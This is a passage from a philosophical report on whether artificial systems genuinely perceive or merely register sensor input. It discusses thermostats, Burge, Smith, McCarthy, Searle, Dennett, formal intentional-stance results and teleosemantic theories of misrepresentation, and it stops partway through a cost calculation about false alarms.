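# Genuine perception and mere sensor registration in artificial systems

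## What registering, representing and perceiving mean

An older household thermostat may contain a bimetallic strip, which is two metals, often brass and steel, bonded face to face. Brass shrinks more than steel as it cools, so the strip bends when the room gets cold, closing an electrical contact that starts the boiler. A person in the same room looks up and sees frost on the window. Both have responded to the cold, but few people would say the strip perceives anything. The person, however, sees the window as frosted, and could be mistaken, because the white film might be dried soap.

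Philosophers and psychologists describe this contrast as one between perceiving and merely registering, and they disagree about what the difference is. Much of the argument has concerned animals and plants. It now extends to whether machines perceive, because systems built on neural networks can name the objects in a photograph, answer questions about them, or reach out and pick one up, which looks much more like what the person does than what the strip does.

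### From covariation to accuracy

A transducer converts one kind of signal into another. A microphone, for example, turns pressure waves in the air into a varying voltage. Transducers are useful because of reliable covariation, which means that the output changes with the input in a regular way across the conditions in which the device normally works. A smoke detector's alarm covaries with smoke when the probability of the alarm given smoke, P(alarm | smoke), is much higher than P(alarm | no smoke). The first need not be 1 or the second 0, so the alarm still covaries with smoke even if shower steam occasionally sets it off.

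Registration is covariation that has a function in a sensing system. Tyler Burge (2014), in *Reply to Block*, describes registrational states as ones that "correlate with, are caused by, and function to correlate with" features of the environment. Gross, in *Perception and the Origins of Temporal Representation*, a critical study of Burge's theory, describes the dependence more loosely, saying it can be statistical, counterfactual or causal. The metal strip in the thermostat depends on temperature in all three ways. Its curvature and the temperature change together over a winter, it would have been straighter this morning if the room had been warmer, and the heat of the air makes it move. The frost on the window also depends on temperature in these ways, but it doesn't register temperature because tracking temperature isn't its function. The strip has that function because an engineer put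 it in the thermostat to track temperature, while a light-sensitive cell in an eye has its function because of evolution.

Unlike a registration, a representation can be correct or incorrect. It has an accuracy condition, which is how the world would have to be for the representation to be correct. A road map that shows a bridge at a bend in the river is correct if there is a bridge at that bend, and incorrect if a flood has carried the bridge away. The person's perception of frost is likewise accurate only if there is frost on the pane. In Burge's account, perceptual states have accuracy conditions by their nature and registrational states do not. The phrase "by their nature" matters because anyone can stipulate that a certain bend in the strip means fifteen degrees. According to a review of Burge's book *Origins of Objectivity* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he accepts that philosophers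 can contrive such conditions for thermostats and plants, but thinks doing so is trivial because the conditions don't help explain the states.

The distal stimulus is the object or property in the surroundings, such as the frost. The proximal stimulus is the stimulation it causes at the sensor, in this case a pattern of light on the retina. When a friend walks away down a street, the friend's image on the retina shrinks while the friend stays the same height. A small nearby object and a large distant one can also cast the same image, so the retinal image alone doesn't determine which is there. The thermostat has a similar problem. Its strip bends with the temperature of the air touching it, which may be colder than the rest of the room if the thermostat is mounted in a draught.

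To believe something is to take it to be so, for example that it froze overnight. Burge thinks that beliefs have propositional structure, roughly the structure of a sentence, and that this structure lets people use them in inference. From the belief that it froze overnight, a person can infer that the pipe in the shed may have burst. He thinks perceptions have a structure closer to a noun phrase, such as "that white patch" rather than "that patch is white". An intention is a commitment to bring something about, such as going out to check the pipe. If it did not freeze, the belief is false and the person should give it up, but if the pipe is still unchecked, the person still has to carry out the intention.

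### A word with two nearly opposite uses

The late Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher of computing, used "register" to mean taking the world as consisting of objects that have properties and stand in relations, which no thermostat can do. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, quotes him on agents who "register—that is, find intelligible, conceptualize and categorize" the world so that they can speak and think about it. Smith held that registering the world in this way is an achievement of intelligence, and that early AI research had wrongly treated it as a given.

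Smith's example of the islands in Georgian Bay, Ontario, which the London Review of Books' *Insanely complicated hopelessly inadequate* retells, illustrates the idea. Each island has a clean outline on a map, but in an aerial photograph that also shows the rock under the water, it is hard to tell where an island stops or even how many there are. A person who counts the islands has already divided up the scene, and could have divided it differently. Smith (2009), in *God, Approximately*, remarks that people register the world in partly distinct ways for different purposes and in different cultures, which would make little sense if said of bimetallic strips.

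Smith also set a very high standard for registering an object. Keer (2022), in *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again*, quotes a case from Smith's last book, *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*. A user tells a computer to copy a file to the USB stick in slot A, but a trickster swaps the stick for another just before copying starts, and the computer writes the file to the wrong stick. Smith objects less to the mistake than to the computer's inability to distinguish the stick the user meant from whatever is in the slot. In his terms, the computer has not registered the stick at all, though in Burge's terms it can be said to register the presence of a stick, because the electrical state of the port covaries with that presence and has the function of doing so.

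"The thermostat registers the cold" is therefore close to a truism on Burge's usage and false on Smith's. This report follows Burge's usage but relaxes it in one respect. Calling a state a registration leaves open whether it also represents something, and "mere registration" means that it does not. Burge and Smith share some common ground despite their different terms. *Extruding Intentionality from the Metaphysical Flux* (Toribio, 1999) quotes Smith asking for an account of why someone who looks out of the window sees a tree and not a pattern of electromagnetic radiation. Burge's theory of perception also starts from this gap between the distal (the tree) and the proximal (the radiation).

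### Representing, perceiving and being conscious

Arguments about machine perception often conflate whether a system represents anything, whether it perceives, and whether it is conscious, in the sense that there is something it is like to be that system. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others without further argument.

Many representations are not perceptions. The belief that dolphins are mammals is about something and is correct, but holding it isn't enough to perceive anything. Burge also distinguishes perception from the mental maps some animals use to navigate. These maps draw on the senses without belonging to any one of them, and he counts them as cognition. By the same reasoning, a map of a city inside a computer model would be a representation, but finding it would not show that the model perceives the city.

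The verbs of perception also cause confusion. Matthen points out in *Plants Sense. But Only Animals Perceive* that "see" and "hear" normally take an object, so people move almost without noticing from asking whether a plant can see to asking what it sees. He observes that an organism might be sensitive to darkness, and simply grow sleepy as a result, without sensing *that it is dark*. People make the same shift when they say a car's camera "sees" a cyclist, which may or may not be harmless.

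Burge separates consciousness from representation. In an interview with Carlos Muñoz-Suárez, *Anti-Individualism and Perceptual Representation* (2014), he says that pains and tickles are in themselves neither accurate nor inaccurate, which would make them conscious states that represent nothing. Some philosophers disagree and take a pain to represent damage to the body. Burge also thinks that two people could both see a fire engine as red even if red looked different to each of them. In his view, the colour a person sees a thing as having depends mainly on patterns of causal relations to the environment, while the felt quality depends mainly on the brain. If he is right, a complete account of what a machine represents would not settle whether its states feel like anything, or what they feel like.

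### Seven test cases

The criteria for perception are easier to compare when applied to the same examples. The simplest example is a thermostat, which has one sensor and one response, though some philosophers have attributed beliefs even to thermostats.

Matthen describes how plants detect gravity. When the stem tilts, dense bodies inside certain cells sink to one side, and the cells then emit a chemical signal that makes the stem turn as it grows. The sinking bodies are the receptors, and the cells that hold them are the transducers. Pea tendrils, which wrap around a support, coil after contact in the light but stay straight after rubbing in the dark. In experiments that M. J. Jaffe published in 1977, tendrils that he had rubbed in the dark coiled as soon as they were exposed to light, up to two hours later, so something in the plant had stored the effect of the touch.

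Jumping spiders are small hunters with eight eyes. The large front pair resolves fine detail over a narrow field, and the others detect movement over a wide one. A spider turns towards something that moves, inspects it, stalks it and leaps. Some species take detours during which they cannot see the prey. Jumping spiders have tiny nervous systems and no language, yet they direct their behaviour at distant things.

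A driverless car carries cameras and usually radar or lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. In a common design, software combines the readings into a running list of nearby objects, each with an estimated position and speed. A planning program then chooses a path, and a controller steers and brakes. In some newer designs, one trained network performs most of the steps between receiving camera images and choosing a path.

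The remaining three cases are neural networks of related construction. To a computer, a picture is a grid of pixels with three numbers apiece, for red, green and blue, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels comes to 150,528 numbers. An image classifier passes these through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple non-linear function, and the result is a new list of numbers, or vector. Training adjusts the weights so that the vectors become useful for telling the labelled categories apart. The last layer produces one score *z* for each label, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

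P(label *i*) = exp(*zᵢ*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ*)

A classifier's probabilities always sum to 1, so one with only the labels "cat" and "dog" will divide all its confidence between them when the picture shows a teapot. We also shouldn't assume from the name "classifier" that the system classifies things as a perceiving animal does. Matthen argues in *Visual Concepts* that an animal's visual classifying serves the activities through which the animal gains knowledge, and that being affected differently by different objects is not enough to count as classifying them.

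A vision-language model takes images and text and produces text. Typically, one network cuts the picture into small square patches and computes a vector for each. Another step converts these vectors into the format that a language model uses for tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The language model processes the picture vectors along with the vectors for the user's question and gives a probability for every possible next token. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats this until the answer is complete.

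A vision-language-action model turns a camera image and an instruction, such as "put the cup on the shelf", into a command for a robot's motors. Engineers usually build one by training a vision-language model further on recordings of robots at work. For a robot arm, the command may be just seven numbers: three to shift the gripper, three to rotate it, and one to open or close it. Some models produce these numbers as if they were words, and others compute them directly in a separate component. The robot makes the small movement, the camera supplies a new image, and the cycle repeats, often several times a second.

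### The candidate criteria

Philosophers have proposed a number of conditions that a system must meet in order to perceive. Some of them combine two or more.

- The system's sensory states must be able to be wrong about the surroundings.
- The system must have perceptual constancy, the capacity to represent a distal property as the same while the proximal stimulation varies.
- It must sense things as distinct from itself.
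- It must have concepts, and be able to form beliefs about what it senses.
- What it senses must be available to its goals, plans and varied behaviour, and not only to one fixed response, so that it can act on intentions and for reasons, perhaps to a greater or lesser degree.
- Its perceiving must be conscious.

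## The thermostat objection

Philosophers often test a criterion for perception by asking whether a thermostat would meet it. If it would, they usually conclude that the criterion is too weak. The objection turns on three claims, where C stands for whichever criterion is on trial:

1. Any system that meets C perceives.
2. A thermostat meets C.
3. A thermostat does not perceive.

Suppose a system perceives whenever it has an internal state that varies with some feature of its surroundings and controls what the system does. A thermostat would then perceive, because its strip bends as the room cools and the bend starts the boiler. Anyone who is sure that thermostats do not perceive must therefore deny that this condition is enough for perception.

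A defender of C can argue that the thermostat does not really meet it, or can accept that thermostats perceive. The same argument works for belief, and the best-known texts are mostly about that version, but some reasons for denying that a thermostat has beliefs are not reasons for denying that it perceives.

### McCarthy's three beliefs

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, accepted that thermostats have beliefs. *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (McCarthy, 1979) describes a thermostat that turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the set temperature, turns it off when the room is a degree above, and otherwise leaves it alone. McCarthy ascribes three possible beliefs to it (that the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribes no opinion to it about whether the heat is on or who won the battle of Waterloo. He also doesn't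 require it to understand the concept "too cold", because he takes the structure of the sentence "The room is too cold" to belong to our language and not to the thermostat.

McCarthy set conditions for ascribing beliefs to a machine. He wrote B(*s*, *p*) for the claim that a machine in state *s* believes the sentence *p*. With a good choice of B, the machine's beliefs should be consistent, include their obvious consequences and change sensibly as information comes in. The machine should also tend to do what it believes will achieve its goals. If two sets of beliefs account for the same behaviour, the smaller set is better, so a stone gets no beliefs because it does nothing that needs explaining. The thermostat meets these conditions, but only barely, because it does no reasoning.

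McCarthy conceded that nobody needs talk of belief to understand a thermostat, and that he was partly trying to provoke people. But he also found it useful when the upstairs of his house was too hot. He wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold there, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was cold. In fact, a controller had tried to shut off the flow but couldn't because a valve had stuck. Talk of belief separates faults in sensing from faults in acting, which need different repairs. For the same reason, McCarthy would say that a thermostat still knows whether the room is too cold after someone has cut its wires to the furnace.

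### Searle's reply

The philosopher John Searle used McCarthy's thermostat against what he called strong AI, the view that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980), he says people are speaking metaphorically when they say that a thermostat perceives changes in temperature or that an automatic door knows when to open. He thinks people talk like this because tools are extensions of human purposes.

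He says that the study of the mind starts from facts such as that humans have beliefs and thermostats don't, so a theory that denies this refutes itself. He states openly that he is asserting this without argument, but he does explain why it matters. If thermostats had beliefs, so would telephones, adding machines and light switches, and a science of the mind could no longer explain what distinguishes minds from everything else.

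McCarthy's *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980) rejects that last step. McCarthy had not said that all machines have beliefs. He thought it useful to ascribe beliefs to a system only when this is the best way to express what someone knows about it, as is sometimes the case with thermostats. If you tell a child that a candle held under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, the child can predict that the furnace will shut off. He compared the thermostat's beliefs to the numbers 0 and 1. A number system should include both, although nobody would invent one just to count empty sets and single objects.

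I think McCarthy has the better argument about whether minds would be everywhere, because his conditions exclude stones and are at least meant to exclude telephones.

 

A weakness of his answer is that if belief depends on what "someone" knows, a thermostat could have beliefs relative to a child but not relative to the engineer who built it.

### Dennett's lectern and Dennett's thermostat

The philosopher Daniel Dennett tried to remove this dependence on the observer in *True Believers* (1981), where he describes a way of predicting behaviour that he calls the intentional strategy. You treat a thing as a rational agent, work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act on them. If this strategy reliably predicts much of a system's behaviour, he says, the system is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer".

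Taken loosely, the strategy works on anything. Dennett gives the example of a lectern, which stays put just as it would if it believed it stood at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to remain there. He excludes the lectern because we already knew it would do nothing and chose its beliefs to match. But engineers can also predict a thermostat without mentioning beliefs, and a good enough physicist could predict a person that way. Dennett replies that such a physicist would still miss a real pattern, which exists whether or not anyone needs it to make predictions. For example, a stockbroker could order 500 shares of General Motors with countless different movements of the fingers and vocal cords, and the market would react the same way to all of them.

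He then playfully grants the thermostat about half a dozen beliefs. Even these are too many, since it has no concept of heat or of a boiler. We can say at most that it believes some A is too F and that doing K will help. The same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if someone connected it to different equipment.

Dennett next adds to the device:

- an eye that can pick out shivering people, and an ear so that people can tell it how cold they are
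- enough geography to infer that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December
- the ability to choose and buy fuel and to check the weather stripping

Each addition gives the device's internal states more connections to the world and to one another. This makes it harder to find another job the device could do without being reorganised, and so harder to interpret its states as being about water or trains. Eventually only one interpretation is workable in practice, though Dennett says others always remain possible in principle. At that point we say that the device has beliefs about heat and about this room.

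Searle would deny that these additions help. He imagines himself inside a robot, following English rules for manipulating Chinese symbols. Unknown to him, some of the symbols come from the robot's camera and others move its limbs. He understands only the rules, and he concludes that the robot has no mental states. However, this argument is about systems that owe their abilities to a program, and a bimetallic strip doesn't run one. His denial that a simple thermostat believes anything therefore rests on his starting assumption rather than on the Chinese room argument.

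### One machine, four minds

A small example shows how little a thermostat's behaviour settles. A Moore machine is a device with inputs, internal states, a rule that gives the next state, and outputs that depend only on the current state. A thermostat without McCarthy's neutral band is a Moore machine that needs only two inputs, *x* and *y*, and two states, 1 and 2. Input *x* puts it in state 1 and input *y* puts it in state 2, whatever its previous state. It sends a current only in state 1.

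The labels are neutral because "cold" and "hot" would already interpret the inputs. To explain the behaviour by beliefs and goals, we must say what the machine takes its inputs to mean, what it believes the current does, and what it wants. We assume that without the current, the room's temperature drifts the other way. Each cell below gives the goal that makes the machine's behaviour rational.

| | It believes the current warms the room | It believes the current cools the room |
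|---|---|---|
| *x* means cold, *y* means hot | Keep the room moderate | Make the room extreme |
| *x* means hot, *y* means cold | Make the room extreme | Keep the room moderate |

In the top right cell, for example, the machine sends a current to chill a room that it believes is already cold, and stops the current to let a hot room get hotter. This interpretation gives the machine a strange desire, but it predicts exactly the same behaviour as the ordinary one.

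The arithmetic is simple. Let *m* be +1 if *x* means cold and −1 if it means hot. Let *e* be +1 if the machine believes the current warms and −1 if it believes the current cools, and let *g* be +1 for the moderate goal and −1 for the extreme one. The interpretation fits whenever

*m* × *e* × *g* = +1

Watching the machine tells us the product and none of the factors. Reversing any two of them leaves every prediction unchanged.

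The obvious reply is that the top left cell is correct because the thermostat is connected to a boiler, and boilers warm rooms. Dennett similarly says that the thermostat's state concerns one boiler and not another because the thermostat is attached to that one. But this explanation depends on the wiring, which is not part of the machine's rules and which an electrician could change in a few minutes.

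McCarthy expected rival interpretations like these to be rare in systems of practical interest. He compared the search for beliefs to breaking a cipher, where people almost never find two solutions unless the message is very short. A two-state thermostat is like a very short message in that it allows more than one interpretation. McCarthy gave a second interpretation of his own thermostat, with one belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be, and said it wasn't clear which interpretation was better.

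### Formal accounts of as-if agency

Researchers have since made these interpretations mathematically precise. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, use the partially observable Markov decision process, a standard kind of decision problem in which an agent cannot see the true state of its world. The agent receives observations that depend on the hidden state, chooses actions that may change that state, and collects rewards. Its best strategy is to keep a probability for each possible hidden state, update these probabilities by Bayes' rule, and choose the action with the highest expected reward.

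Biehl and Virgo start from a Moore machine, whose transitions may be random, and ask whether it could be solving a problem of this kind. An interpretation assigns a set of probabilities to each internal state of the machine. It must be consistent, meaning that when an input moves the machine to a new state, the probabilities assigned to that state are the ones Bayes' rule gives. The machine's outputs must also be the best actions given those probabilities and the rewards.

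The two-state thermostat passes under a simple model. Suppose the room is equally likely to be cold or hot at every step, regardless of what came before, and the sensor is right 90% of the time. State 1 then stands for a 90% probability of cold and state 2 for a 10% probability. If the thermostat is rewarded for sending a current when the room is cold and withholding it when the room is hot, it always takes the best action.

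Now suppose that the temperature never changes and the sensor is as unreliable as before. After one reading of *x*, the probability of cold is 90%. After a second it should be

0.9 × 0.9 / (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) ≈ 0.99

The thermostat has only state 1 for both situations, so the interpretation fails. A machine's internal workings therefore rule out some beliefs. A false belief can still pass, because Biehl and Virgo require only that the beliefs are consistent, not that they match the real environment. For example, the thermostat passed with a model in which heating a room has no effect on its later temperature.

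McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, start instead from a system's outward behaviour, which they describe as a rule that gives the probabilities of its actions after any history of inputs. They pair this rule with an imagined environment that supplies the inputs and emits a success signal the system cannot observe. They assume the system's goal is to make success happen at least once. If no other behaviour would make success more likely in that environment, they count the environment as a permissible account of what the system believes and wants.

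They prove that every system has at least one such account, though it may be trivial. If success is certain whatever a system does, then everything it does is optimal, as with the lectern. They also show that some account can specify a system's behaviour as the only optimal one if and only if the system is deterministic. A thermostat is deterministic, so some account makes its behaviour the only optimal one, but other accounts can fit it too, as the table above shows.

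Their most surprising result is about how the attributed beliefs change. Imagine a sailor with a radio that can send but not receive. The coastguard is listening on channel A or channel B, with equal probability, and a message on the right channel gets through 80% of the time. The sailor calls once on A and hears nothing, as she would in any case. An onlooker has learned nothing and still gives A a probability of one half. But the sailor's next call matters only if the first one failed, so she should choose it as if it had failed. On that assumption the probability of A is

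(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) = 1/6

and she should switch to B. McGregor and colleagues call this way of updating value-laden filtering. It follows Bayes' rule, but it conditions on the goal not having been reached as well as on what the system sensed and did, even if the system has in fact succeeded. For a system without limits on its memory or reasoning, it is always permissible to attribute beliefs that change in this way. With such limits it sometimes isn't. They also show how to construct an alternative account that updates in the ordinary way and gives the same chance of success, so behaviour does not determine even how a system revises its beliefs.

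These results strengthen the thermostat objection against one kind of criterion. If C requires only that some set of beliefs and goals makes a system's behaviour rational, then everything meets C, not just the thermostat. The mathematics cannot show that thermostats lack beliefs, because it relates behaviour to descriptions of behaviour, and what a sceptic thinks is missing may be something else. McGregor and colleagues therefore take no position on whether "true" agents must meet further conditions. They think it worth knowing in what sense a thermostat behaves like an agent even if the sceptics are right. Biehl and Virgo propose calling a system together with its interpretation an agent, but they offer this as one of several possible definitions, and say they adopted its assumptions for precision, not realism.

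### Criteria that a thermostat fails

A defender of a behavioural criterion can instead narrow it. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993), the philosopher Jonathan Bennett does this with what he calls the unity condition, under which talk of beliefs and desires is legitimate only if it unites episodes of behaviour that otherwise have nothing in common.

He imagines a sea creature that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it meets a certain chemical. Saying that it wants food adds nothing, because one kind of stimulus produces one kind of movement. Another animal might dig, chase or wait, after quite different sights and smells. Each time, it does something likely to get it food, or something that would be likely to if its surroundings were what they resemble, which allows for mistakes. Here the idea of getting food identifies what the episodes have in common,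 which a list of stimuli and movements cannot do.

A thermostat fails this test because "when the strip bends, the boiler starts" describes everything it does. A jumping spider, which may take a detour out of sight of its prey before it leaps, does much better. Bennett accepts that meeting the condition is a matter of degree, but he points out that some things can still fail to meet it to any degree.

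McCarthy also had a kind of unity in mind. He observed that, across all possible thermostats, the beliefs he ascribes to them vary less than their mechanisms for measuring temperature. But this similarity unites different devices, whereas Bennett wants the explanation to unite the varied behaviour of a single creature. We can also group thermostats simply by what they are for, as we do with corkscrews.

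Jerry Fodor drew the line differently in *Why Paramecia Don't Have Mental Representations* (1986). He worried that without a principled place to stop attributing mental states, we would have no good reason to deny them even to paper clips. His proposal depends on which properties a creature can respond to. Temperature and brightness figure in laws of nature, so a physical law can link them directly to a response. No such law covers the property of being a crumpled shirt, because crumpled shirts can be any colour or fabric and can reflect light in endless ways. Fodor argued that a creature must represent properties of this second kind to respond selectively to them. A paramecium, a single-celled organism, responds only to properties that figure in laws of nature, and so does a thermostat.

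The proposal faces a serious difficulty because its test may be circular. Whenever someone reacts to a crumpled shirt, light with particular physical properties has reached their eyes, and perhaps those properties alone could explain the reaction. To show that the person is responding to the shirt's being crumpled, we may already need to know that they represent it as crumpled, which is what the test was meant to establish.

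Image classifiers make the problem more pressing. An engineer could train one on photographs of laundry until it labelled crumpled shirts correctly in most colours and kinds of lighting. If that counts as responding to crumpledness, then by Fodor's test the classifier represents it, and a critic can repeat the thermostat objection using the classifier as the example. This version of the objection would be weaker, because far fewer people are certain that a classifier represents nothing.

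*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026), a theoretical paper from the company Wyrde AI, proposes minimum requirements for agency rather than belief. They are perception, intent, constraint, feedback and a capacity to weigh what matters in a situation. Ferreira argues that feedback can explain how a system pursues a target once it has one, but not how one target comes to matter more than another. That is a plausible description of what a thermostat lacks. But the account includes perception among its requirements, so it cannot also explain what perception is.

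### Do thermostats really not perceive?

The objection depends on the claim that a thermostat does not perceive, which Searle treats as obvious. But people do say that thermostats sense the cold, and dismissing this as metaphor assumes that thermostats do not perceive. Searle's reasons for denying that thermostats have beliefs also do not apply well to perception. He asks whether the metal on the wall could have beliefs that are strong or weak, nervous, dogmatic or superstitious. People do not see things dogmatically either, so a thermostat's inability to be dogmatic is no evidence that it fails to perceive.

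There are two better arguments for the claim. The first is that the bending of the strip explains everything the thermostat does, so we have no reason to add a percept. This argument, like Burge's complaint that representational descriptions of thermostats are trivial, gives us a reason not to say that thermostats perceive, which is weaker than a reason to think that they don't. The second argument starts from the four interpretations in the table. If nothing makes it true that state 1 concerns cold rather than heat, the state doesn't present the room as being any particular way, so it is not a perception. This would be decisive if we had only the thermostat's behaviour to consider, but the thermostat also has a history and a designer, and several philosophers think that a state's function can fix what it is about.

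The best case for saying that thermostats perceive, in a minimal sense, starts with McCarthy's candle. The flame heats the strip while the room stays cold, and the thermostat behaves as it would in a hot room. This fault is different from a stuck valve, and calling it a misperception marks the difference with a word people already understand. Dennett's additions to the thermostat support a second argument. It is hard to name the addition that turns a device that perceives nothing into one that perceives, and someone who thinks perception comes in degrees can avoid naming it by starting the scale at the simple thermostat. They can also explain that this sounds absurd because people associate "perceives" with conscious experience or concepts, neither of which the minimal claim includes.

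The argument from gradual change is weaker than it looks. We can't say which grain of sand turns a few grains into a heap, but that doesn't make one grain a small heap. The candle example is more persuasive, though "misperception" may only mean that the thermostat fails to do what its manufacturer intended, as a blunt knife does. Accepting minimal perception would also change the question about machines more than it would answer it. A driverless car would perceive, but so would the thermostat in its cabin, and we would still want to know how the car's use of its cameras differs from the thermostat's use of its strip.

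## Whether a sensor state can be wrong

Saying that McCarthy's thermostat makes a mistake when a candle warms its strip implies that the strip's bend was about the room and was incorrect. Many philosophers hold that a state represents something only if it could misrepresent it, so if "mistake" is the wrong word, the bend may not represent the room at all. The strip did work normally, bending exactly as far as metal at that temperature should.

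### Why covariation leaves no room for error

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* uses the name "crude causal theory" for the view that a state represents whatever causes it. Its example is a person who glimpses crumpled paper blowing down a street and takes it for a cat. Because the paper caused the person's "cat" state, the theory implies that the state means *cat or crumpled paper*, and so the person was right. Every apparent error adds to the state's meaning in the same way. Fodor called this the disjunction problem, since a disjunction is a statement joined by "or".

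Choosing the strongest correlation doesn't help. Imagine a smoke alarm that sounds 100 times, 90 times because of smoke and 10 times because of steam from a shower. Then

P(smoke | alarm) = 0.9, but P(smoke or steam | alarm) = 1

If the alarm represents whatever it covaries with best, it represents *smoke or steam* and has never given a false alarm. Misses raise a similar problem. Cummins notes in *Covariance II* that not all cats cause a "cat" state. Similarly, a smouldering cushion may give off too little smoke to trigger the alarm. But if the alarm represents only the smoke that triggers it, failing to go off for the cushion is not an error.

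Under the philosopher Fred Dretske's strict definition, a state R indicates a condition C only if the probability of C given R is 1, as long as certain background conditions hold. A ringing doorbell indicates a visitor if only visitors ring doorbells in that neighbourhood. If squirrels began to ring them too, a ringing bell would no longer indicate a visitor at all, so it could not indicate one falsely. To explain how a state can be wrong, Dretske therefore needed something that the state could keep even when indication fails.

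### Error as a failure of function

A thing can fail to perform its function and still have it. The heart's function is to pump blood, and that is still its function during a cardiac arrest. Most of these philosophers prefer a theory on which a thing's function is the effect for which selection favoured things of its type. Hearts also make a thumping noise, but the noise didn't help our ancestors survive, so making it isn't a function of the heart.

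Dretske proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. The state is wrong when it occurs without the thing it is supposed to indicate. Theories that explain representation by function in this way are called teleosemantic.

In "Misrepresentation" (1986), Dretske looked for a natural example of error in marine bacteria that cannot tolerate oxygen. The bacteria contain tiny magnets, called magnetosomes, that align with the earth's magnetic field and so direct them down into sediment with little oxygen. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up to their deaths. As the 2022 revision of *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains, Dretske saw that whether this is a mistake depends on how one describes the magnetosomes' function. They are wrong if their function is to indicate where there is little oxygen, but right if it is to indicate the direction of the local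 magnetic field. On the second description, the bacteria die because the field no longer leads to safety.

The same question arises about the frog, which flicks its tongue at flies but also at small pellets moving past it. Ruth Millikan answers it by looking at how the frog uses the signal from its eyes. In her terms, the visual system produces the signal and the prey-catching system consumes it. She holds that the signal represents what it had to correspond to on the past occasions when prey-catching helped frogs survive. That was food, because only food could nourish them, so a frog that snaps at a pellet has misrepresented it as food.

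Karen Neander looks instead at what the visual system responds to. Nutritional value has no effect on a frog's eyes, so natural selection cannot have favoured frogs for responding to it. It favoured a response to things that are small, dark and moving, and that is what the state represents. The pellet is all of these, so the frog is right about it. Neander's account still allows for error, because frogs with damage to a brain region called the thalamus will try to catch things that are not small, such as an experimenter's hand or even their own limbs.

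In *Teleosemantics*, Papineau (2016) sides with Millikan about the pellet but thinks the frog's state represents a flying insect. Catching an insect leads to swallowing it, digesting it and eventually leaving offspring, so one could equally say the state represents stomach filler or reproductive success. He chooses the insect because the prey-catching system has done its own job once it catches one, even if the stomach then fails.

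These accounts disagree about which errors are possible, but they all allow a simple sensory state to be wrong without anyone interpreting it. Covariation alone would not make such error possible. The states of gravity-sensing cells in a plant stem could also be wrong, because natural selection gave those cells a function.

### Which link in the chain?

In a thermostat with a bimetallic strip, the room's temperature, the strip's temperature, the strip's curvature and the state of the circuit normally vary together. We can therefore read a closed circuit as representing a cold room, a cold strip or a bent strip. A candle held near the strip can open the circuit in a cold room. This is an error if an open circuit represents a warm room, but not if it represents a warm strip or a straight one. The distality problem is the problem of explaining how a state can represent something out in the world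 rather than a nearer link in the causal chain.

The same problem arises for human vision, which can respond to a tree only by responding to patterns of light. Smith raises it by asking why people see a tree and not radiation.

Neander's solution distinguishes means from ends. Selection may have favoured a system for responding both to a distal property and to the proximal stimulation that property causes. In that case, the system's state represents the distal property as long as responding to the stimulation was a means of responding to the property, and not the reverse. If we let an engineer's choices stand in for natural selection, the account works for the thermostat. The engineer wanted a strip that responds to its own temperature because it would thereby respond to the room's. The closed circuit therefore represents a cold room, and the candle produces an error. But the account does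 not make the bacteria wrong about oxygen, because oxygen doesn't act on their magnets.

Dretske's more demanding answer required a creature to be able to learn new ways of detecting the same distal thing without limit, so that no fixed list of stimuli could replace that thing as what its state represents. Giving the bacteria a light sensor as a second way to find the sediment would not be enough, because their state might then represent *magnetic north or dim light*. Barry Loewer objected that a creature stops learning when it dies, which completes the list. The requirement also seems to rule out error in senses that work from birth.

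Peter Schulte (2018) emphasized perceptual constancy. Garson (2019), in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, reports Schulte's view that a sensory state has distal content only if a constancy mechanism produces it and two further conditions hold. A plain thermostat seems to lack such a mechanism, because nothing in it corrects for a draught. On this view, its state would not be about the room, even if the engineer intended it to be.

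Garson objects that the core of this solution is a restricted version of Dretske's, and that Schulte gives no argument for the restriction. He also finds one of the further conditions, on the naturalness of what a state represents, ad hoc. Schulte published a reply in 2022. The restriction matters for machines because it determines whether simple sensors represent the world. If the only reason to accept it is that it gives the result people want about simple sensors, it can't also be evidence for that result.

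In *Liberal Representationalism* (2016), Marc Artiga defends the view that representations are far more widespread than most philosophers suppose, and occur even in the cells of the retina and in the states that trigger fixed behaviour in simple animals. Critics treat this as a reason to reject the theories that imply it, but Artiga finds the implication acceptable. One attraction of his position is that if representing something consists in having the right function and the right relation to the world, then a bacterium that has both represents something, and representation is not something extra that a simpler explanation could omit.

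A liberal still has to say what the bacterium represents. Artiga (2021) himself writes in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* that the significance of this kind of indeterminacy is "hard to exaggerate". Liberalism also makes representation a poor test for perception, though a liberal can accept that many things represent their surroundings without perceiving them.

### False alarms in a perfect detector

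Burge thinks teleosemantics confuses two kinds of failure. He sees a "root mismatch between representational error and failure of biological function" (quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews). In his view, natural selection favours useful responses, and accuracy in itself is not a biological function.

A calculation shows how far apart usefulness and accuracy can be. Suppose that an animal hears a rustle and that the probability of a predator is *p*. Ignoring a predator costs the animal 100 units, fleeing from nothing costs 1, and the other two outcomes cost nothing. The average cost of fleeing is then 1 − *p*, and the average cost of staying is 100*p*. Fleeing is better whenever

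1 − *p* < 100*p*, which means *p* > 1/101

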